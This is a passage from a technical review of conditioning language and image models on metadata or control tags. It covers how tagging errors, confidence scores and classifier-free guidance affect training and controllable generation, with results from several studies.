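Findings from other studies differ on which tags speed up training. Fan and colleagues found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched one given ordinary training on 100 billion tokens, while quality scores and 576 fixed combinations of topic and format made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues then used free-form descriptions of topic and format written by a language model. Training with these descriptions gave an average of 47.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for both the fixed combinations and ordinary training. Full addresses gave 47.7%, the domain alone 47.2%, and the rest of the address alone 46.9%.

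One control weakens this apparent case for open-ended tags. When every document started with the same five meaningless tokens, the average was 47.1%. These tokens carry no information about the document, so a gain of half a point doesn't prove that the model used a tag's content. More information didn't always help, either. Combining the address with a fine-grained quality score sped up early training, but the final result was about the same as without tags.

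Training with tags can also make a model perform worse without them, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found for short prompts. That may be part of why MeCo needs its final phase.

None of these studies deliberately mislabeled documents. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the free-form descriptions and surely made mistakes, but a small average gain on benchmarks can't show how often a user who supplied such a description would get the wrong kind of text.

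### Hundreds of learned features

Castillo and colleagues wanted to combine the flexibility of free descriptions with a fixed list of tags. They cut documents into segments of 128 tokens and ran each separately through Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, showed which of 65,536 features were active. The researchers used another language model to discard the unclear features, then grouped the rest by similar descriptions and chose 844 groups, or units, covering 7,208 features.

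A unit counts as active if any of its features fires on any token in the segment. A typical segment has about 100 active units. For each segment, the program draws a random number, usually about a dozen and at most 48. It marks that many units as present, starting with those most active compared with their usual level. It then marks a random selection of other units as absent and leaves out the rest.

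A separate encoder processes these tags. The main network can use the encoder's output but can't change it, so a prompt can't directly overwrite the tags. The researchers also replaced the continuation at 15% of segment boundaries with text from another document, which makes the preceding text a poor guide to what comes next, so the model has to rely on the tags. At these boundaries, the units marked as absent are the ones the original continuation would have activated much more strongly than the replacement does.

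The tagging rule probably causes several kinds of error. If each feature fires by mistake on one token in 10,000, a unit with the median five features would be wrongly active in 6% of segments, and the largest unit, with 176 features, in about 90%. Marking the strongest units first should remove many of these errors, because accidental activity is probably weak. Processing each segment separately also hides context, just as scoring single sentences does. At the altered boundaries, the rule compares strengths, so it could mark a unit as absent even when it is weakly active.

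Whether these tags are wrong depends on what we take a unit to mean. Most are correct by definition as records of the autoencoder's activity, and the model learns what text goes with each unit. The errors that matter to a user are mismatches between a unit and its English description. If a unit described as "medical terms" also fires on recipes, a user who asks for medical terms may get recipes. The descriptions the researchers started with were often empty or wrong, so they generated new ones. They checked 150 features by hand and agreed with the language model's decisions to keep or discard them about 80% of the time.

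To measure steering, Castillo and colleagues asked their 3-billion-parameter model to answer ordinary questions while expressing one of 100 new concepts. A language model rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Tags computed from example texts | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| Tags from a one-sentence description, with learned correction | 1.14 | 0.93 |
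| Tags from a one-sentence description, no correction | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Prompting Qwen2.5-3B | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Prompting Pythia-2.8B after training on steered examples | 1.61 | 1.08 |

Without steering, the model scored 0.27, so the tags work, but a model of similar size trained with concepts in its prompts scored higher. Under an attack that optimized four artificial tokens to suppress the concept, the model steered by example-based tags kept 81% of its score, while the trained Pythia model kept 33%.

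The one-sentence interface shows how a free description can be used to select from a fixed set of tags. It converts the sentence and every unit's description into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them. The resulting selection had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the selection calculated from example texts, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A small learned correction raised this to 0.41 on new concepts.

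The steering scores changed much less, from 1.10 to 1.14. Two almost unrelated selections of units can therefore express the same concept about equally well, which suggests that many requests have no single correct set of tags.

The interface also handled negation poorly. When the researchers described what the text should avoid, the model produced more of it. Reversing the tags for the unwanted concept worked better.

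Neither Castillo and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues test wrong tags in training, but one of Castillo and colleagues' results suggests that wrong tags could do considerable harm. An older version of their model scored 92% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when it received tags computed from the correct answers. The final version scored 35% with tags it had predicted itself. The correct tags revealed the answers, so the 92% score doesn't measure the model's knowledge, but it shows how closely such a model can follow its tags.

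### Captions that are partly wrong

The closest direct evidence on errors in free descriptions comes from image generators trained on captions. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 400,000 captioned pictures from the web and had two vision-language models, LLaVA and Share-Captioner, write longer captions. They used GPT-4o to list the objects in 1,000 captions of each kind and check three times whether each object was in the picture. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of captions and tested it with 800 prompts about position, color, number and other features.

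| Captions | Average words | Objects named | Objects not in the picture | Prompts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

A LLaVA caption names an average of about 1.1 objects that aren't there. If such mistakes are independent, only about 30% of LLaVA captions are free of them, compared with 65% of the original captions. The original captions would score better under a matrix that treated each whole caption as right or wrong, but training on the longer LLaVA captions produced a better generator. Their many correct details apparently outweighed the extra mistakes. The error rate alone is a poor guide to a caption's value, since Share-Captioner had both the highest error rate and the best result.

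Machine-written captions are usually right about most things, but most of them contain an error. In the study of slight corruption, by contrast, Chen and colleagues swapped at most a fifth of the captions, and the swapped captions were wrong about nearly everything.

A vision-language model can invent an object because it often appears in similar sentences, such as a fork after a mention of a plate. Yu and colleagues therefore used LLaVA to calculate how predictable each caption word was from the preceding text without the picture. If a word was too predictable, they reduced its weight in the part of the image generator that connects words to the picture. The method uses no transition matrix and needs no list of possible captions.

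The results were mixed. With Share-Captioner's captions, the share of prompts followed rose from 41.5% to 43.0%, and FID improved from 27.1 to 24.6. With LLaVA's captions, the share rose from 38.8% to 40.3%, but FID worsened from 27.3 to 31.5 and accuracy on object counts fell from 21% to 12%. The method was also sensitive to its threshold, and at most two of the five settings tested beat ordinary training. These gains are weak evidence because the paper is an unfinished draft and the two captioners appear to be mixed up in its comparison of settings. The idea is also flawed because an object can be predictable and still be in the picture, such as a fork next to a plate.

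### What could replace the full matrix

The simplest substitute uses a single error rate for every tag. Suppose that a share ε of documents receive a tag drawn at random, with common tags drawn more often. The text under each tag is then a mixture of the right kind and ordinary text from the whole corpus, which suggests the loss

loss = −log[(1 − ε) · p(x | ỹ) + ε · p(x)],

where p(x) is the model's probability for the document without a tag. This works for any number of tags. If we use the untagged prediction only to calculate the weights, it takes one extra forward pass, or about a third more compute. The model can learn p(x) by training on some documents without tags, as most of these studies already do. But real errors are rarely this random, and the loss would also give less weight to correctly tagged documents that happen to be unusual for their tag.

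Separate error rates for each attribute are more realistic, but measuring them takes a lot of checking. Suppose an attribute is present in 1% of segments and the tagger misses a fifth of those. Only about one in 500 untagged segments is then a miss, so finding 100 misses requires checking about 50,000 segments for that attribute alone. Yu and colleagues also measured only one kind of error, which is how many of the objects named in a caption are missing from the picture (an entry of S). They did not measure how many objects in the picture the caption leaves out. Both kinds of error matter to a user who asks for a picture without a cat.

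Even with known error rates, the forward-corrected loss would take too much computation. The probability of a text given 12 attributes doesn't split into 12 factors, so the program would have to sum over 4,096 combinations. Relabeling before pretraining would again take less computation, using a classifier that estimates each attribute from the text and the recorded tag. This also relaxes the assumption of independent errors, because the classifier can learn that a "medicine" tag is less reliable on text about cooking, provided it has trusted examples of both.

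For continuous scores, statisticians use measurement-error models, which treat the recorded score as the true score plus an error. In the simplest version, a single number describes the typical size of the error. Suppose true quality scores average 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. If both follow bell curves, 64% of the variation in the recorded scores is real, so a document with a recorded score of 4.5 has an expected true score of

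3.2 + 0.64 · (4.5 − 3.2) ≈ 4.0.

If the scorer is equally accurate on all documents, replacing 4.5 with 4.0 only renames the tag, and the model learns nothing new. The adjustment helps when accuracy varies. For example, if scores for short texts are less reliable, they should move further toward the average. A fuller correction would train the model on each document under several plausible scores, with weights that also depend on the text. Either way, the developer needs some trusted scores to detect the scorer's systematic errors.

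Errors in free descriptions could be modeled similarly in an embedding space, where descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. A function would give the probability of each recorded description from its distance and direction from the true one, replacing the separate row for every description. It would automatically cover new descriptions. Such a function can also be small. The learned correction that Castillo and colleagues use to match sentences to units has only about 52,000 parameters. However, that correction was trained on targets calculated from example texts, so it doesn't show that a function could learn the errors from noisy descriptions alone.

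Distance in an embedding space is also an unreliable measure of how serious an error is. "A recipe with nuts" and "a recipe without nuts" probably lie close together, so the function would treat confusing them as a small mistake. The failure with negated descriptions suggests that this is a problem in practice. Captions with invented objects pose a related problem, because the error always adds something plausible, unlike random noise around the true description. A developer would probably do better to split each description into separate statements and check the most important ones.

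## Can the model be told how reliable each tag is?

A transition matrix is hard to measure when there are many tags, and it describes a classifier's errors poorly if they depend on the text. But most classifiers output a score, which often shows which decisions were close. A developer can give the model that score next to the tag during training, then request only the most reliable score level when generating text.

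### Confidence as a second input

Dufour, Besnier and colleagues (2024), in *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion*, applied this idea to image generators and called it coherence-aware diffusion (CAD). Each training image has its usual condition y and a coherence score c between 0 and 1, which estimates how well the condition fits the image. The network receives both, and the loss is otherwise the ordinary one:

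loss = ‖ε − output(xₜ, y, c, t)‖,

where ε is the noise added to the image. The images with noisy label ỹ and score c are still a mixture of true classes, but the shares now depend on c:

p(x | ỹ, c) = Σ_y S_c(ỹ, y) · p(x | y, ỹ, c).

If every label with a score of 1 is correct, the mixture at c = 1 contains only one class, and a user who requests that level gets the right class. If labels with a score of 0 are unrelated to their images, the network learns to ignore those labels. Training never inverts a matrix, so heavy noise can't produce huge or negative weights.

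The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as higher levels contain fewer errors. In the running example, the classifier tags 125 of 1,000 documents "bad", and 45 of those are acceptable. Suppose 65 of the 125 have high scores, and only 5 of those 65 are acceptable. A model that matched the data would then produce acceptable text 8% of the time for "bad, high confidence", compared with 36% for "bad" alone. This works even if all the false alarms are crime novels, provided most of them score close to the cutoff.

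However, the model learns p(x | y, ỹ, c = 1), which covers only examples that are easy to classify. Text generated for "bad, high confidence" would be mostly open insults, with little veiled hostility.

### Tests on captions, classes and layouts

Developers usually deal with unreliable captions by discarding them. According to Dufour and colleagues, the LAION-5B dataset kept only 10% of the 50 billion image–caption pairs first collected. They instead kept all their pairs, scored each one with MetaCLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image, and divided the scores into eight levels. They compared a CAD model of 188 million parameters with three alternatives, using the guidance strength that gave each its best FID:

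| Training | FID | CLIP score (match to caption) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 | 25.96 |
| Loss weighted by coherence | 98.3 | 25.15 |
| Three lowest levels discarded | 85.8 | 26.52 |
| CAD | 69.4 | 26.16 |

Discarding gets a slightly better CLIP score, but 36 human judges preferred CAD's images 95% of the time for quality and 89% for following the prompt. The human result deserves more weight, because a model closely related to the CLIP scorer also produced the training scores.

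For class labels, Dufour and colleagues added artificial errors to ImageNet. They gave each image its own error probability, switched its label at random with that probability, and calculated the coherence score from it. The scores were therefore as good as they could be. Each cell shows FID, then label fidelity:

| Label noise | Ordinary | Low scores discarded | CAD | CAD with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
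| Mild | 11.09, 26.4% | 8.53, 38.9% | 8.17, 36.7% | 5.95, 67.9% |
| Medium | 14.38, 16.8% | 10.20, 33.8% | 9.11, 32.7% | 5.95, 67.9% |
| Heavy | 20.10, 10.0% | 12.00, 29.2% | 11.39, 24.8% | 6.70, 52.3% |

Clean labels gave an FID of 7.56 and a fidelity of 47.5%. Without guidance, CAD has the best FID, but discarding unreliable labels gives better fidelity at every noise level. The last column isn't a fair comparison, because the other models ran without guidance. Guidance also reduced the variety of the images, with recall falling from 0.615 to 0.477 under mild noise. The identical results for mild and medium noise may be a copying error.

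The third test used maps that mark which object belongs where in a picture, with a confidence score for every pixel. On the ADE20K dataset, CAD lowered FID from 33.67 to 30.88 and raised the overlap with the requested layout from 22.6% to 23.7%. Without captions, the pixel scores raised the overlap from 5.3% to 11.8%, but a single score for the whole picture lowered it to 3.1%. Part of the pixel scores' advantage comes from information about shape rather than reliability, because confidence drops at the edges of objects and the scores therefore show outlines that the map may lack.

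Wu and colleagues later tested CAD against DELTA on CIFAR-10. With 40% symmetric noise, CAD had a class-wise FID of 19.66, compared with 29.84 for the uncorrected model and 13.85 for DELTA. With 40% asymmetric noise, CAD lowered class-wise FID only from 14.70 to 14.33. Its overall FID was worse than the uncorrected model's in both cases. Under symmetric noise, every label is equally likely to be wrong, so a score can help only if it comes from comparing the picture with its label. That comparison is harder when the errors swap cats and dogs, which may be why CAD gained so little under asymmetric noise.

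Dufour and colleagues name unreliable scores as CAD's main limitation, and this is a serious problem for text. In the audit by Minder and colleagues, most documents with the highest harmfulness score were harmless, so a model asked for that level would mostly produce harmless text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that common quality classifiers mainly measure how closely a document matches a chosen set of good documents in style or subject, so a high score may be weak evidence of quality.

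### Marking unreliable examples in text generation

Language researchers tried a similar method before CAD. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, trained a model to turn tables of facts about people into sentences. In the dataset, WikiBio, 62% of the reference texts contain information that isn't in the table. Filippova tagged each training example with one of five levels of unsupported content, then requested the lowest level when generating text.

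One version calculated the tag from the share of words in the sentence that don't appear in the table. The other compared two language models, only one of which received the table. A word counted as unsupported if the model with the table predicted a different word and also gave the actual word a lower probability than the model without the table did. Human raters then judged sentences for 200 tables:

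| Training | Faithful to the table | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | 4.5 |
| Tags from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 |
| Tags from two language models | 66% | 4.5 |

Training on only the cleanest fifth of the data worked less well than the overlap tags. An automatic measure of how much relevant information the sentences included fell from 42.0 to 37.7, compared with 40.9 for the tags. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) notes that cleaning has worked on datasets with moderate noise, so the advantage of tags may depend on how much text a filter would remove.

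The two-model comparison could also detect wrong control tags. If a document is less likely with its tag than without it, the tag may be wrong. This should find random errors, but it would miss systematic ones, because a model trained on thousands of crime novels wrongly tagged "bad" will assign the next crime novel a higher probability with that tag than without it.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also provides evidence for keeping doubtful text in pretraining. Unfiltered web text eventually gave a lower loss than the filtered versions, but only with a large enough model and enough training. The experiments measured prediction, not control, so they support keeping the text but don't show how to tag it.

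### Several levels, no tag, or a random gap

A simpler option is to tag only the clear cases. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) divided their corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the samples that scored at least 0.5, and a non-toxic version before 90% of those below 0.1. They didn't tag the samples in between, and about 65% of all samples had no tag.

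They then generated 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 prompts and counted how often at least one was toxic. Averaged over four training setups, putting the non-toxic tag in front of the prompt made this 61% less frequent than with an ordinary model. Replacing the toxic samples with other text reduced it by only 17%. But Perspective API also scored the output. Prabhumoye and colleagues also didn't test a version that tagged the middle range, so we can't tell how much leaving it untagged contributed. They warn that the classifier is biased against marginalized groups. A strict cutoff for "non-toxic" could therefore leave harmless text in some dialects without the tag, and the model would then write less of that text when given the tag.

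The number of levels also matters. In their smallest setup, two coarse values ("toxicity: 0.1" and "toxicity: 0.5") reduced toxic output by 36%, while raw scores with two decimals reduced it by only 7%. Fan and colleagues found the opposite for educational quality. With one decimal place, their model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, while three coarse levels gave no speedup. However, they tested the model with an empty tag, so they measured what it had learned, not whether its output matched a requested level. Control requires enough training examples at the requested level, and two-decimal scores leave few at each. Filippova's five levels or CAD's eight are probably a better starting point.

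Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which brought the model's predictions slightly closer to GPT-3's with almost no increase in toxicity. They suggest that the model needed some training on untagged text, since GPT-3's text has no tags. Random omission removes right and wrong tags at the same rate, so it doesn't correct errors. In the example, 36% of the text tagged "bad" would still be acceptable. Leaving out the 60 low-confidence tags would reduce that share to 8%.

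The model by Castillo and colleagues can already handle such gaps, because its training leaves many units unspecified. A developer who knew which units were unreliable could omit those. During generation, the model fills in the features it expects in the next segment, so the user doesn't have to specify them all.

### Guidance compared with matrix inversion

Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of a label in image generators, requires no confidence scores. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. With a control tag as the condition, the formula is

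log p_guided = log p(next | no tag) + γ · [log p(next | tag) − log p(next | no tag)],

after which the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary sampling, and a higher γ strengthens the tag. An unwanted tag can take the place of "no tag", so that the model moves away from it.

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on ordinary prompts, not faulty tags. With γ = 1.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's accuracy at predicting a passage's last word rose from 73.6% to 81.3%. On math problems, mild guidance improved accuracy but strong guidance reduced it. Guidance requires two predictions per token, which nearly doubles the compute. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that few language-model systems use it.

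For a tagged model, the formula also requires a sensible prediction without a tag. The image generator *Muse* (2023) learns to make one by dropping the caption from a random 10% of training samples. If a developer leaves only uncertain documents untagged, the model learns to associate a missing tag with borderline text, and guidance moves away from borderline text instead of from the average document. Replacing the untagged prediction with one made under the opposite tag avoids this problem.

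It also allows a direct comparison with the matrix. For the first token of a document, inverting S in the running example gives

p(next | toxic) = p(next | "bad") + 0.58 · [p(next | "bad") − p(next | "good")].

Guidance with γ = 1.58 applies the same calculation to log-probabilities. If a token has probability 0.30 under "bad" and 0.10 under "good", inversion gives 0.42 and guidance gives 0.57 before rescaling. If all the other tokens change by the same factor, rescaling lowers this to 0.49, which still overshoots inversion's 0.42. For a token with probability 0.10 under "bad" and 0.30 under "good", inversion gives an impossible −0.02, while guidance gives 0.05.

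Guidance is therefore more stable but less exact. If toxic and acceptable documents never began with the same token, inversion would remove all the acceptable openings, while guidance would reduce their share from 36% to about 4%. Guidance can also favor a strange token merely because it is even rarer under the other tag. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) prevents this by blocking tokens with a very low probability under the normal prompt.

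The right strength also changes with the text. To correct the "good" tag at the start of a document, inversion needs a factor of 0.04 instead of 0.58, because so few "good" documents are toxic. After the earlier prompt of 100 mildly toxic tokens, it needs a factor of 3.5. *Muse* increases guidance steadily during sampling to keep its images varied. For a user who supplies only a tag, guidance should instead be strongest at the opening, where a wrong tag does most of its harm. Stopping guidance after the first 100 tokens or so would also save most of the extra compute.

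### When guidance makes the errors worse

Guidance favors whatever text is most overrepresented under a tag relative to the corpus, whether or not it belongs there. Suppose toxic documents are 10% of the corpus, the classifier catches a random 80% of them, and they make up 64% of the documents it tags "bad". They are then 6.4 times as common under that tag as in the corpus. If the false alarms are a random sample of acceptable documents, acceptable text is only 0.4 times as common under the tag as in the corpus, and guidance suppresses it. But if the classifier flags every crime novel and war report and no other acceptable text, those documents go from 4.5% of the corpus to 36% of the documents tagged "bad". That makes them 8 times as common, so guidance favors them even more than toxic text.

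The table shows the share of acceptable text that a user would get for "bad", if guidance compared the tag with untagged text and sampled whole documents ideally:

| False alarms | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random acceptable documents | 36% | 3.4% | less than 0.01% |
| All crime novels and war reports | 36% | 41% | 58% |

A developer can check for this danger without a full matrix by reading a trusted sample of the tagged documents, sorting the errors by kind, and seeing whether the classifier flags any harmless kind of document more consistently than it flags toxic text.

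Confidence scores may help where plain guidance fails. Dufour and colleagues' version of guidance compares the same label at c = 1 and c = 0. The text equivalent, which none of these text studies tried, would compare "bad, high confidence" with "bad, low confidence". In the earlier example with 65 high-confidence documents, γ = 2 would lower the acceptable share from 8% to about 0.3%, even if all the false alarms were crime novels. But if the classifier gives its highest scores to its false alarms, the same comparison would favor them.
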